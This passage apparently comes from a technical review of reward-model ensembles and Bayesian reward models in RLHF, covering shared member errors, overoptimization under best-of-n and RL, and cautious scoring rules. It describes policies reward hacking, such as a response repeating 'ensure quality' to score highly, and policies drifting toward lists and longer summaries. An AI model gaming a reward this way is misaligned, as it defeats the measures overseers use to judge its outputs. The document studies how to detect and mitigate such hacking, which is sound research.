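If ensembles fail because they approximate the posterior poorly, a reward model with an explicit prior and posterior might do better. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, built one with the Laplace approximation. They fine-tuned a reward model based on a language model of 70 million parameters using low-rank adaptation, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. They then fitted a normal posterior to the added weights. For each response, this gives

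$$r(x,y) \sim \mathcal{N}\big(r_{\text{MAP}}(x,y),\, \Lambda(x,y)\big)$$

where $r_{\text{MAP}}$ is the score of the trained model and $\Lambda$ is the variance.

The posterior mean here is the single model's score, so when the single model failed the best-of-n test, the posterior mean failed too. With up to 12,500 responses per prompt, the gold reward eventually fell while the learned score rose. An ordinary ensemble's mean did significantly better. Reinforcement learning against a single reward model produced an extreme example of the same problem, a response that kept repeating phrases such as "ensure quality" and scored 7.1 on the reward model but −0.9 on the gold model.

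The Bayesian treatment helped only when Yang and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the variance or standard deviation from the score. Applying such a penalty to an ensemble of Laplace models helped further. The estimated uncertainty was therefore informative, but these gains came from using a cautious score and don't show that the posterior mean itself helps. Hahami and colleagues observe that a cautious score is only as informative as the posterior used to compute it.

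Calling a reward model Bayesian evidently doesn't give its mean the guarantee, but the failure doesn't show that an exact posterior mean would overoptimize. In the earlier example with one comparison, the mean of the Laplace approximation was about a quarter below the exact posterior mean. The prior may also have described the gold reward poorly.

Their combined method also omits part of the uncertainty. It treats the errors of the $K$ ensemble members as independent, which gives the mean a variance of $\frac{1}{K^2}\sum_k \Lambda_k$. With five members that each have a variance of 1, this is 0.2. If the members instead represent different regions of one posterior, the variance is 1 plus the variance between their scores. Tuning the size of the penalty can correct for the factor of 5 between 0.2 and 1, but not for the missing variance between members' scores.

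Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, changed the reward model itself. Their reward is a sum of non-negative factors, such as a tendency to refuse unsafe requests. Each response has its own strength for every factor, and the factors have weights that apply to all responses. Both have priors that encourage most values to be near zero. Training fits an approximate posterior $q$ by maximizing

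$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(D \mid \theta, \Phi)] - \eta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\theta) \,\|\, p(\theta)\big) - \eta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\Phi) \,\|\, p(\Phi)\big)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the factor strengths and $\Phi$ for the factor weights.

They tested it with best-of-n, up to $n = 405$, on responses from two small Gemma models. An ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model was overoptimized as $n$ grew, while the Bayesian model's rewards stayed in line with the gold reward. They did not include an ensemble in this test, only a three-member mean ensemble in their accuracy comparison. With the older Gemma model and 40,000 training examples, that ensemble improved accuracy on held-out comparisons by about one percentage point over a single model, and the Bayesian model improved it by about five.

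The better gold curve is hard to attribute to the posterior. Standard variational inference sets $\eta = 1$, but Duan and colleagues used $10^{-5}$ because it gave the best average accuracy. At that value, the prior on each response's factors has almost no influence on training, so the fitted distribution may be far from the posterior under the stated priors. Reducing $\eta$ by another factor of ten changed RewardBench accuracy only from 72.5% to 72.7%, compared with 64.5% for the ordinary model.

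Their model also differs from the ordinary one in having non-negative factors, extra layers and a learning rate five times as high. The correlation between its scores and response length was 0.12, compared with 0.49 for the ordinary model, on a set of comparisons where the worse answer was deliberately longer and better formatted. A model that depends less on length gives an optimizer less to exploit, whether or not it is close to any posterior.

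### Separating a better posterior from a better model

Neither study shows an explicit posterior mean outperforming an ensemble mean under optimization, because the ensemble mean did better in Yang and colleagues' experiment and Duan and colleagues' best-of-n test had no ensemble. The designs also could not have shown that a better approximation to the posterior caused a better result, since that requires changing only the inference method while keeping the network, data and prior the same.

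One feasible version of the test would train a small output head on a frozen language model. The experimenter could compare the reward predicted by the most probable weights, the mean reward of a deep ensemble, and the mean reward from a long run of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which comes close to the exact posterior mean in a model of this size. Best-of-n sampling would apply the same optimization pressure to all three.

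If the experimenter draws many gold rewards from the prior and generates labels with the Bradley-Terry model, the exact posterior mean must pass on average, so any additional overstatement by the ensemble mean measures its approximation error. The experimenter could then repeat the test with labels from an independent gold model or from people. If the sampler's mean repeatedly failed this test too, the prior or the likelihood would be wrong, and a closer approximation to that posterior wouldn't help. If the ensemble earned more gold reward than the sampler, it would be the better reward model for that task, but its mean still wouldn't be the posterior mean.

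## Finding errors that all members share

An ensemble mean can fail under optimization because its members make the same mistakes on the same responses. Adding more members of the same kind does not remove these mistakes, and the members' scores do not reveal them. To find them, a developer needs members that do not make them, or information from outside the ensemble.

### How much error averaging removes

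Suppose each of $K$ members has an error with variance $\sigma^2$ on a response, and the errors of any two members have correlation $\rho$. The variance of the summed errors contains $K$ variances and $K(K-1)$ covariances, each equal to $\rho\sigma^2$. Dividing by $K^2$ gives the variance of the mean error:

$$v = \frac{K\sigma^2 + K(K-1)\rho\sigma^2}{K^2} = \sigma^2\Big(\frac{1}{K} + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\rho\Big)$$

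As $K$ grows, $v$ falls toward $\rho\sigma^2$, the variance of the shared error, but never below it. The table uses $\sigma^2 = 1$ and includes the upper bound that Afrin and Shihab proved for the average overstatement in best-of-100, $\sqrt{2v\ln 100}$.

| Members | $v$ if $\rho = 0.5$ | Limit on overstatement | $v$ if $\rho = 0$ | Limit on overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.03 | 1 | 3.03 |
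| 5 | 0.6 | 2.35 | 0.2 | 1.36 |
| Infinitely many | 0.5 | 2.15 | 0 | 0 |

When the correlation $\rho$ between members' errors is 0.5, averaging five members already gives most of the possible benefit of averaging. The effective number of members in an ensemble of size $K$, $K/(1+(K-1)\rho)$, is the number of independent members whose mean would be equally accurate. It is 1.7 for five members and can't exceed $1/\rho = 2$, however large the ensemble is.

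The spread measures only the error that members do not share. Its expected square is $(1-\rho)\sigma^2$, or 0.5 in this example. A developer who assumed independent errors would divide 0.5 by five and estimate the variance of the mean's error as 0.1, when it is 0.6.

### Why the scores cannot reveal a shared error

Afrin and Shihab prove that no statistic of the members' scores can detect a shared error. Write member $k$'s score for response $y$ as $r_k(y) = q(y) + e_k(y)$, where $q$ is the true reward and $e_k$ the error. Take any function $h$ of the response and define

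$$q'(y) = q(y) + h(y), \qquad e_k'(y) = e_k(y) - h(y)$$

Then $q'(y) + e_k'(y) = r_k(y)$ for every member $k$ and response $y$. The two worlds have different true rewards and different shared errors but the same scores, so any statistic of the scores, such as the mean, the spread or the correlation between members, has the same value in both.

For example, five members might all give a long answer a score of 3. The answer may be worth 3, or it may be worth 0 and every member overrates it by 3. Telling these cases apart requires either an outside measure of quality, which Afrin and Shihab call an anchor, or an assumption about what kinds of error are possible.

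### Different pretraining and different fine-tuning

Members can share more or less of their training history. Eisenstein and colleagues measured how much this matters by pretraining five T5 language models at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of web text. They then fine-tuned each model five times for each of three tasks, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, giving helpful answers in a dialogue, and writing summaries that stay faithful to a news article.

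The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. The largest summarization models (3 billion parameters) averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. But the models' scores differed on responses that one of them had selected. In best-of-64, a reward model scored its chosen summary 2.88 on average, compared with 0.67 for an unselected summary. Reward models that shared its pretraining scored the chosen summaries 2.63 on average, and those with different pretraining scored them 2.35.

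Models with different pretraining thus exposed an overstatement of 0.53, while models with the same pretraining exposed less than half of it. With the smallest reward models, those with the same pretraining exposed only about a quarter. These figures leave out any error that all 25 models share.

Pairs of the largest models picked the same summary out of 64 in 43% of cases if they shared their pretraining, and in 26% if they did not. During reinforcement learning, the models' rankings of the policy's outputs diverged further, especially under a weak KL penalty.

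Eisenstein and colleagues compared two kinds of five-member ensemble. The members of a pretrain ensemble have different pretraining seeds, while those of a finetune ensemble share one pretrained model. They scored the results with a larger T5 reward model. In best-of-64 summarization with the largest members, responses chosen by the pretrain ensemble's mean beat the unoptimized policy's on 90.0% of prompts, compared with 87.3% for the finetune ensemble's mean and 85.3% for a single model. For best-of-32 dialogue, the figures were 81.6%, 80.5% and 77.9%.

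The methods differed more clearly under reinforcement learning. The table gives the larger model's average reward for summarization policies as the KL penalty weakened from $\beta = 0.03$ to $\beta = 0.01$.

| Reward model size | Single model | Finetune ensemble, mean | Pretrain ensemble, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | −0.46 → −1.78 | −0.46 → −1.31 | −0.34 → −0.82 |
| 770 million | 1.51 → 1.43 | 1.66 → 1.56 | 1.85 → 2.04 |
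| 3 billion | 1.59 → 1.73 | 2.09 → 2.36 | 2.00 → 2.37 |

If a score is a posterior-mean reward, weakening the penalty cannot lower expected true reward. When the penalty was weakened, the finetune ensemble's reward fell at two of the three member sizes, and the pretrain ensemble's fell only at the smallest. The two ensembles were nearly tied with the largest members. For dialogue with the smallest members, weakening the penalty from 0.05 to 0.025 cut the finetune ensemble's reward from 1.50 to 0.04 and the pretrain ensemble's from 1.75 to 1.22.

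The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the members, so it probably had some of the same faults. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used PaLM 2, a language model that was not trained on those data, as a judge. Ensembles still did better than single models, but PaLM 2's judgments showed more overoptimization than the larger reward model's scores. These results, based on human preferences, are less encouraging than those Coste and colleagues obtained with a gold model's labels.

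### Faults that the members rewarded

Eisenstein and colleagues then examined what the optimized policies wrote. They trained policies on the mean of a pretrain ensemble and on each of its members separately, and found five faults that averaging did not prevent:

- In dialogue, about half of the answers came to contain lists. Lists appeared in only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the human data.
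- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length.
- The longest passage that these summaries copied from the post also doubled.
- Summaries trained for faithfulness became much shorter.
- They also left out numbers.

Lists became this common under the ensemble mean even though they did so under only three of the five members. So a fault can survive averaging without affecting every member.

In the faithfulness task, the members may have judged faithfulness correctly. A short summary without numbers makes few claims that could contradict the article. The labels covered faithfulness but not informativeness, so even a perfect posterior over faithfulness would favor such summaries. Varying the members' pretraining also changed the results on this task very little.

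Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that optimization moves a policy into regions far from the training data, where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way. The labels contained a slight preference for longer summaries and for copying, which optimization greatly amplified, but no visible preference for lists.

### Auditing an ensemble against outside measures

Afrin and Shihab ran two audits of reward models from different developers. In the first, they measured the errors of two DeBERTa models, a Gemma model and a Mistral model against a Llama-based reward model outside the ensemble. On responses from two small language models, the four were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent members, which corresponds to an average error correlation of about 0.55. Increasing the ensemble from one member to four reduced the overstatement in best-of-32 from 1.19 to 0.80 for one language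 model and from 1.27 to 0.69 for the other. The quality lost by not picking the best candidate fell less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45.

The effective number of 1.5 could be too low or too high. Noise in the Llama-based model counts as shared error, which lowers the number. If that model shares some of the members' faults, the audit misses them and the number comes out too high.

The second audit could judge correctness more reliably because it used 320 grade-school mathematics problems with known answers. Five reward models scored 32 attempts at each problem by a language model with 360 million parameters. Afrin and Shihab tested every subset of the five on 120 held-out problems. Choosing answers by the mean score of all five gave a correct answer for 10.0% of these problems, 2.8 percentage points more than single models achieved on average (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). The mean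 also overstated the quality of the chosen answers less than single models did. Weighting the models by their error covariances did not give significantly better choices than the plain mean.

At least one of the 32 attempts was correct for 37% of the test problems, but the ensemble failed to select a correct attempt for most of those problems. Averaging helped a little on one task, with a very weak generator that got only 3% of its attempts right. The audit selected among fixed candidates and did not train a policy.

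Turning such measurements into a guarantee takes far more data. Afrin and Shihab derived an upper limit on the variance of the ensemble's error, using pairs of responses with two anchor scores each. With 80 pairs, the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, while the estimated variance was typically 0.017. They calculate that a useful limit would need about 100,000 pairs.

### What a posterior would have to include

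A posterior can allow for shared errors if its prior does. Suppose true rewards have variance 1, and five members' scores have errors with variance 1 and correlation 0.5. The highest of 100 ensemble means then averages 3.17. A Bayesian who knows the correlation multiplies 3.17 by $1/(1+0.6)$ and correctly expects a true reward of 1.98, while one who assumes independent errors multiplies by $1/(1+0.2)$ and expects 2.64.

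The same reasoning applies to hypotheses about the labels. Suppose that on obscure topics, labelers consistently picked long answers over brief ones. One hypothesis is that the long answers were better, which would give one particular long answer a reward of 3. Another is that the labelers couldn't check the facts and went by length, in which case its reward would be 0. If the developer gives the second hypothesis a probability of 30%, the posterior-mean reward is 2.1.

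Five reward models trained from one base model on these labels would all learn the first hypothesis. Their mean would be 3 and their spread close to zero. The second hypothesis would get zero weight because no member represents it, as with the point-mass prior described earlier. Under Bayes' rule, more comparisons from the same labelers would leave the odds of the two hypotheses unchanged, because both predict the same labels. The 30% has to come from another source, such as fact-checking a sample of long answers.

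### Errors from the base model

A reward model inherits some of its preferences from the language model it starts from. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson et al., 2026) compared reward models trained on a Llama and a Gemma base with identical data and settings. Each model scored every word in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. The Llama-based models ranked words about achievement and freedom higher than the Gemma-based models did, and ranked words about love and relationships lower. The base models' word probabilities differed in the same way before any preference training.

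More comparisons narrowed the gap, but closing most of it took about 100,000, and even then Qwen-based models differed from the other two. Llama and Gemma reward models from other developers still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons, although their training method deliberately preserved part of the base model. Christian and colleagues tested mostly one-word answers, so the size of the effect on full responses is less certain.

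Members built on the same base model would agree about such words. Adding members built on other base models makes part of the shared error show up as disagreement, and averaging can then cancel some of it. Using different pretraining seeds has some of the same effect, but changing only the fine-tuning seed has very little.

Ensemble members with different base models can still make many of the same errors. Evidence comes from LLM judges, language models prompted to evaluate answers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges were worth 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item in the whole set. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 judge configurations were worth about 2.6 independent votes. Their errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families.

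Stronger models may share even more of their remaining errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested three leading judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Each was right on 91% to 93% of comparisons, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Ten judges built from five smaller open models were equivalent to 3.5. Retraining one judge with a new seed added the equivalent of only 0.11 independent judges.

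Low correlation is not enough, however. Hossain and colleagues found that a mixed group of 11 strong and weak judges was equivalent to 3.8 independent ones, but its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong judges alone.

Models also share errors on tasks other than judging. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 models made rough numerical estimates, and their errors on the same questions correlated at about 0.65. Errors were not detectably more similar between models from the same family than between models from different families. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) notes that averaging repeated estimates from one model leaves its bias on each question unchanged. All these correlations are across questions, so they are only a rough guide to how reward models err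 on competing responses to one prompt.

### Errors from the comparisons

Changing the base model doesn't remove a misleading pattern in the labels. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined four reward models, two built on Gemma and two on Llama, all trained on the same preference data. They rewrote responses to make pairs that were as similar as possible except for one exaggerated feature, such as length, jargon or vagueness. The reward models disagreed with the majority of human judges on 39% of these pairs, and on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness.

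The training labels may explain part of the effect. Annotators had picked the response with jargon 54% of the time when only one of the two contained it, and the response with a list-like structure 66% of the time when only one had it. A reward model can learn such a feature as a shortcut even if annotators preferred those responses for other reasons. All four models may also have acquired some of these preferences in pretraining, so the study does not prove that the labels caused the whole effect.

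Bootstrap resamples would not expose the problem, since every resample contains roughly the same imbalance. Members trained on labels from different groups of annotators, or on preferences collected in different ways, are more likely to disagree. A developer can also target a fault directly, but only if someone has already thought of it. Bharadwaj and colleagues fine-tuned reward models on extra pairs in which the exaggerated response always lost. The models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between how often models and people preferred the exaggerated response fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points.

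### Errors from the model of human choice

Even unlimited, carefully collected comparisons can produce a shared error if the Bradley-Terry model misdescribes how people choose. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied labels that depend on something the reward model can't observe, such as who the labeler is. They proved that a Bradley-Terry model fit to such labels ranks responses by their average probability of beating the others. This ranking can differ from the ranking by expected reward.

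Suppose an answer without information about grants for low-income families is worth 1 point more to 80% of students, while an answer with it is worth 10 points more to the other 20%, who need it. Including the information has the higher average value, by 2 points to 0.8. But if each student picks the answer that suits them better, the answer without the information wins 80% of comparisons, so every member of an ensemble will learn to prefer that answer.

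When pairwise comparisons favor the option with the lower average score, more data makes the ensemble members more confident in the wrong ranking. *AnyRank* (2026) gives an example in which a robot policy that averages 0.85 ranks below one that averages 0.7. The second policy scores 1 in 70% of trials and 0 in the rest, so it wins most direct comparisons. Bootstrapping did not prevent the error, and confidence in it grew with the sample size.

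Xing describes an error that can't be detected from the labels. If labelers have a constant bias toward a familiar format, the best Bradley-Terry fit adds that bias to the reward and predicts their choices perfectly. Suppose a response in a plain format is truly better by 1 point, but labelers' limited attention halves this difference, and the other response's familiar format adds 1 to its log-odds of being chosen. The learned margin for the better response is then −0.5. Held-out accuracy, calibration and agreement between members would all look fine. Neither a larger network nor more labels of the same kind would correct the margin, because labels alone can't separate the reward from the bias.

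Comparisons can reveal some departures from the Bradley-Terry model. If scores determine the choices, the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A must sum to zero. Xing tested this on 15,001 votes between 32 chatbots and found inconsistencies somewhat larger than chance would produce, so no single set of scores can account for the votes. The test can't detect a constant preference for one format, because such a preference has the same effect as a difference in scores.

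The effect of a wrong choice model depends on how it is wrong. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) shows that a small, carefully constructed bias in behavior can cause an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. It also shows that, under reasonable assumptions, this error grows at most in proportion to the error in the choice model. In simulations, *Human irrationality* (2021) found that people's irrationality harmed reward inference much less than assuming the wrong type of irrationality did.

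An ensemble can include members with different choice models, but labels alone may not be enough to identify the right one, so other kinds of measurement can help. In the visual task that Xing analyzed, people took 2.2 seconds on average when the two options were equally good and 1.4 seconds when they differed most, so response times gave information about the size of a difference that single choices did not. Developers can check factual or mathematical answers directly instead of relying on human choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a distribution of scores for each response, which can expose conflicts between labelers that an ensemble's spread would miss.

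### Where to take outside measurements

Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate each judge's accuracy and which mistakes the judges share. For a reward-model ensemble, a developer could collect trusted scores for several responses to each prompt, put them on the ensemble's scale, and calculate the correlation between the members' errors. The developer could then use the formula for $v$ to predict how much more members of the same kind would help.

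A single average correlation can hide a fault shared by a subgroup of members. Hossain and colleagues found that when a subgroup of judges shared a fault, the measured correlation sometimes fell even as majority decisions became less reliable. It therefore helps to look at the individual responses that members overrate and check whether those responses have something in common.

The trusted scores also need checking. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families as anchors. Their scores had a correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so at least one model was a poor measure of quality on the open-ended prompts. Careful human judgment, with enough time and access to sources, may be the only usable anchor for such prompts.

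Trusted measurements should include responses that optimization has selected. If a shared fault affects one response in 1,000, a random sample of 100 responses will miss it 90% of the time. Best-of-1,000 sampling has a 63% chance of drawing at least one such response, and the ensemble will select it if the members overrate it enough.

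## Choosing between the mean and a cautious score

Cautious scores, such as the minimum and the variance-penalized mean, fall as the ensemble members disagree more. If the posterior is correct and only expected reward matters, cautious scores can't do better than the posterior mean. In the earlier example, one response has a certain reward of 1 and the other has a reward of 3 or 0 with equal probability. Ranking the uncertain response lower reduces the reward by half a point on average. A developer therefore has reason to prefer a cautious score only if they dislike risk or doubt the posterior.

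### Disliking risk

A risk-averse person values an uncertain reward at less than its average. One common way to describe this is to assume that the person maximizes the expected value of $-e^{-r/b}$, where a smaller $b$ means more aversion to risk. The uncertain reward is then exactly as good as a certain reward of

$$-b \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/b}\big]$$

With $b = 1$, this person values the response worth 3 or 0 the same as a guaranteed reward of 0.64, so they would choose the guaranteed reward of 1.

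Whether a cautious score makes sense depends on what the reward measures. If the reward already reflects how the developer would choose between gambles, a penalty counts risk aversion twice. Bradley-Terry rewards are learned from choices between individual responses, so they contain no information about attitudes to risk. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) argues that maximizing expected utility often obscures rare outcomes with high stakes. In principle, expected utility weights a rare disaster by its probability and badness, but the learned reward may understate the badness because a poor answer and a disastrous one both lose nearly every comparison with a good one.

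A variance penalty on each response also ignores how errors combine across prompts. Suppose a policy answers 1,000 prompts, and each answer's reward has a normal posterior with variance 1. If the errors are independent, the average reward has a variance of 0.001, and someone with $b = 1$ who cares about that average should subtract only 0.0005 from it. If a single unknown fact determines all the errors, the variance stays at 1 and they should subtract 0.5. Penalizing each response separately lowers the average by 0.5 in both cases.

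*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) trains one policy to raise the average KL-penalized reward of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of its responses to each prompt. The user chooses the degree of caution by setting $\alpha$ when running the model. The method is meant to reduce the risk of sampling a low-scoring response, but it does not protect against a reward model that scores a bad response highly.

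### Doubting the posterior

Optimizing a cautious score sometimes produced more gold reward than optimizing the ensemble mean. Risk aversion can't explain this, because with a correct posterior, optimizing the cautious score would produce less gold reward on average. The results suggest that the ensemble mean was wrong.

A developer who knows how the mean is wrong should correct it directly. If the mean lacks shrinkage, for example, a variance penalty is only a rough substitute. With a prior mean of 0, a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 9, a score of 4 has a posterior mean of 0.4. Subtracting 0.4 times the noise variance also gives 0.4. But the same penalty turns a score of −4 into −7.6, when the posterior mean is −0.4. This hardly matters in best-of-n, which selects high scores, but reinforcement learning would push the policy too strongly away from unfamiliar responses.

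If the developer doubts all the scores equally, the simplest remedy is to optimize less. Halving every score has the same effect on the best policy as doubling $\beta$, and neither requires an estimate of the spread. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls this approach hedging and gives an algorithm for tuning how strongly best-of-n and related methods select for high scores. Penalizing the spread is worthwhile only if disagreement between members helps identify which scores are unreliable.

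### Two log-exponential scores

Hahami and colleagues derive an optimistic score and a cautious one from the same posterior. For the optimistic score, they imagine that each response either succeeds or fails, and that its chance of success is $e^{r/b}$, with rewards shifted so that the highest possible reward is 0. The derivation has three steps:

1. Average over the uncertain reward, which gives a success probability of $\mathbb{E}[e^{r/b}]$.
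2. Treat the reference model as a prior over responses and condition on success. Bayes' rule gives $\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\mathbb{E}[e^{r/b}]$.
3. Find the score that would produce this policy under a KL penalty of weight $b$:

$$r_{\text{opt}} = b \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/b}\big]$$

Uncertainty raises this score above the mean. With $b = 1$, the response worth 3 or 0 has an expected reward of only 1.5 but scores 2.36, so it outranks a response with a certain reward of 2.

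The derivation uses Bayes' rule and assumes that the chance of success grows exponentially with reward, so a reward of 3 makes success about 20 times as likely as a reward of 0. A possible high reward therefore counts for more than an equally probable low one, and the formula doesn't maximize expected reward. The formula suits someone whose goal is success in this sense. However, the usual KL-penalized objective is linear in reward, so the best policy depends on the posterior only through its mean.

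For the cautious score, an adversary replaces the posterior $p$ with another distribution $Q$ to make the expected reward low, but pays a charge for moving away from $p$:

$$r_{\text{caut}} = \min_Q \Big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + b\,\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, p)\Big\} = -b\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/b}\big]$$

The adversary's best choice is $Q \propto p\,e^{-r/b}$, which moves probability toward low rewards. Substituting it into the expression cancels the two reward terms and leaves the formula on the right.

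The formula is the same as the one for a risk-averse person, but $b$ has a different meaning. A risk-averse person's $b$ describes a preference, so a better reward model is no reason to change it. Someone who doubts the posterior should increase $b$ as evidence for the posterior accumulates.

If the posterior is normal with mean $\mu$ and variance $s^2$, the two scores are

$$r_{\text{opt}} = \mu + \frac{s^2}{2b}, \qquad r_{\text{caut}} = \mu - \frac{s^2}{2b}$$

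Hahami and colleagues set $b$ equal to the KL penalty's weight $\beta$ for simplicity, though they note the two can differ. This gives developers one fewer setting to tune, but it can make the variance penalty very large. With $\beta = 0.01$, the variance is multiplied by 50, so a response with a standard deviation of only 0.2 loses 2 points. The paper reports no experiments, so it gives no evidence that this default works.

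### Five scores and one skeptic

Suppose five ensemble members score a response 2.1, 2.0, 1.9, 2.2 and −1.0, and $b = 1$. The usual ways of combining scores are all related to the cautious formula.

| Rule | Relation to the cautious formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Limit as $b$ grows without bound | 1.440 |
| Minimum | Limit as $b$ approaches 0 | −1.000 |
| Mean minus variance/$2b$ | Exact for a normal posterior, otherwise drops the later terms of a series | 0.504 |
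| Cautious formula | Exact, with each member given probability 1/5 | 0.435 |
| Optimistic formula | Same formula with the signs reversed | 1.845 |

In the cautious formula, the adversary raises the skeptical member's probability from 20% to 84%. This lowers the expected reward to −0.51, and adding the penalty of 0.95 for the change gives a cautious score of 0.435. As $b$ grows very large, the penalty prevents almost any change in the probabilities, so the score approaches the mean. As $b$ approaches 0, the penalty vanishes, and the adversary puts all the probability on the lowest score.

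The variance penalty is close to the exact score here, but not for every value of $b$. At $b = 0.1$, the exact score is −0.84, while the variance penalty gives −7.9, far below any member's score. Hahami and colleagues point out that no distribution over the members' scores could justify such a value.

A variance penalty also treats one unusually low score the same as one unusually high score. Reflecting the five scores around their mean gives 0.78, 0.88, 0.98, 0.68 and 3.88, which have the same mean and variance. The variance-penalized score is still 0.504, while the exact cautious score rises to 1.035. The high score is a reason to distrust the mean if it comes from a flaw in one member that the policy can exploit. But if the five scores represent the posterior correctly, the possible reward of 3.88 is a real advantage.

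With only five members, the variance estimate is very uncertain. If the members are exact samples from a normal posterior, the estimate has a relative error of about 71%, so a deduction that should be 1 point will often come out at 0.3 or 1.7. Reducing the error to 20% would take 51 members. Best-of-n then tends to favor responses whose variance the ensemble underestimates, which is the optimizer's curse applied to the penalty. The exact formula tends to give too high a score in small samples, because they often miss the rare low rewards that affect it most. Hahami and colleagues recommend the variance penalty as the default for small ensembles.

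### When the spread is wrong

The mean is reasonable when a developer has good evidence for the posterior mean and cares about the average outcome. It also works when $b$ is large compared with the spread, since the two rules then nearly agree. The mean ignores the spread, so an error in the spread alone does no harm.

A variance penalty suits a posterior that is roughly symmetric and whose spread tracks the size of the errors. If every standard deviation is half what it should be, the variances are a quarter of their correct size, and dividing $b$ by four fixes the penalty. But no choice of $b$ can fix a spread that is too small for some responses and too large for others.

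The minimum makes sense if a serious fault might lower only one member's score. It discards the other scores, so a single member that wrongly gives brief answers low scores can lower the final score of every brief answer. It also becomes more cautious as the ensemble grows. For independent samples from a normal posterior, the minimum is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean with five members and 1.54 with ten, although the posterior hasn't changed. If the members barely differ, the minimum is almost the same as the mean and offers little protection.

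A cautious score can select a worse response than the mean does. Suppose response A has an ensemble mean of 2.0 with variance 1, and its true reward is 2. Response B has a mean of 1.8 with no spread, because every member makes the same mistake, and its true reward is 0. The mean selects A. With $b = 1$, the variance penalty lowers A's score to 1.5 and selects B. The minimum also selects B unless all five members score A above 1.8. An optimizer that avoids disagreement can therefore move toward errors that all members share, because those errors create no spread to penalize.

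### A pessimistic ensemble with a proof

Some cautious methods have guarantees that don't depend on a prior. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) prove such a guarantee for an ensemble of policies. They build on direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits a policy to comparisons without training a separate reward model. The fitted policy's probabilities, relative to the reference model's, imply a reward for each response.

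Their method, PEPO, splits the comparisons into $L$ separate parts and trains one policy on each, with a small adjustment that makes the implied reward differences more conservative. After a correction puts these policies on one scale, the final policy gives each response a probability proportional to the lowest any of them assigns it. This amounts to optimizing the minimum of the trained policies' implied rewards.

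The proof assumes a finite number of prompts $|\mathcal X|$ and responses $|\mathcal A|$, choices that follow the Bradley-Terry model, and true rewards between 0 and $R_{\max}$. Repeated comparisons must be divided evenly among the parts. With enough members, PEPO's true KL-penalized return falls short of any chosen comparison policy $\pi^*$ by at most roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{C^*\, e^{R_{\max}}\,|\mathcal X|\,|\mathcal A|^2 \log(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

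with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $N$ is the number of comparisons. The coefficient $C^*$ measures how well the data cover the responses that $\pi^*$ gives. If $\pi^*$ always gives one response, and that response makes up 10% of the data for each prompt, then $C^* = 10$. For methods without pessimism, the corresponding coefficient is the largest over all possible policies. A response that makes up 0.01% of the data raises it to at least 10,000, even if no good policy would ever use that response.

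Pessimism makes this difference because members trained on separate data make partly independent errors. With enough members, the lowest estimate is very likely to be below the truth for every response. When it is, the final policy may still miss a good response that the data cover poorly, but an overestimated score can't lead it to choose a bad one.

The guarantee doesn't transfer easily to language models. For 100 prompts with 10 possible responses each and $\delta = 0.05$, the theorem requires 43 members, and the limit on the shortfall grows in proportion to the number of responses. The main experiments used a faster approximation that combines the members one token at a time. Win rates fell during training with ordinary DPO, but two or three members were enough to prevent this. PEPO's best policies beat the initial model 76.1% of the time for Llama and 87.2% for Mistral, compared with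 70.7% and 82.8% for the stronger of two other pessimistic methods. Adding more members made two of the models worse, because each member then had less data.

### Discounting uncertain scores

Instead of subtracting a penalty, Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, divides the ensemble mean $\mu$ by a number that grows with uncertainty:

$$\frac{\mu}{1+\lambda U}$$

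Here $U$ combines disagreement among five estimates of future reward with disagreement among three simulated annotators. In a grid world with trap squares that give a misleading reward, the method reduced trap visits over the last 100 episodes by 93.6%, from 4,289.5 to 274.

The method assumes that errors in the reward grow with uncertainty, and the simulation partly builds this in. One simulated annotator's ratings have a standard deviation of 1.0 on traps and 0.2 elsewhere, so the annotators disagree more on traps. In a smaller grid, disagreement among the value estimates alone reduced trap visits from 16.2 to 4, and adding the annotators reduced them to about zero.

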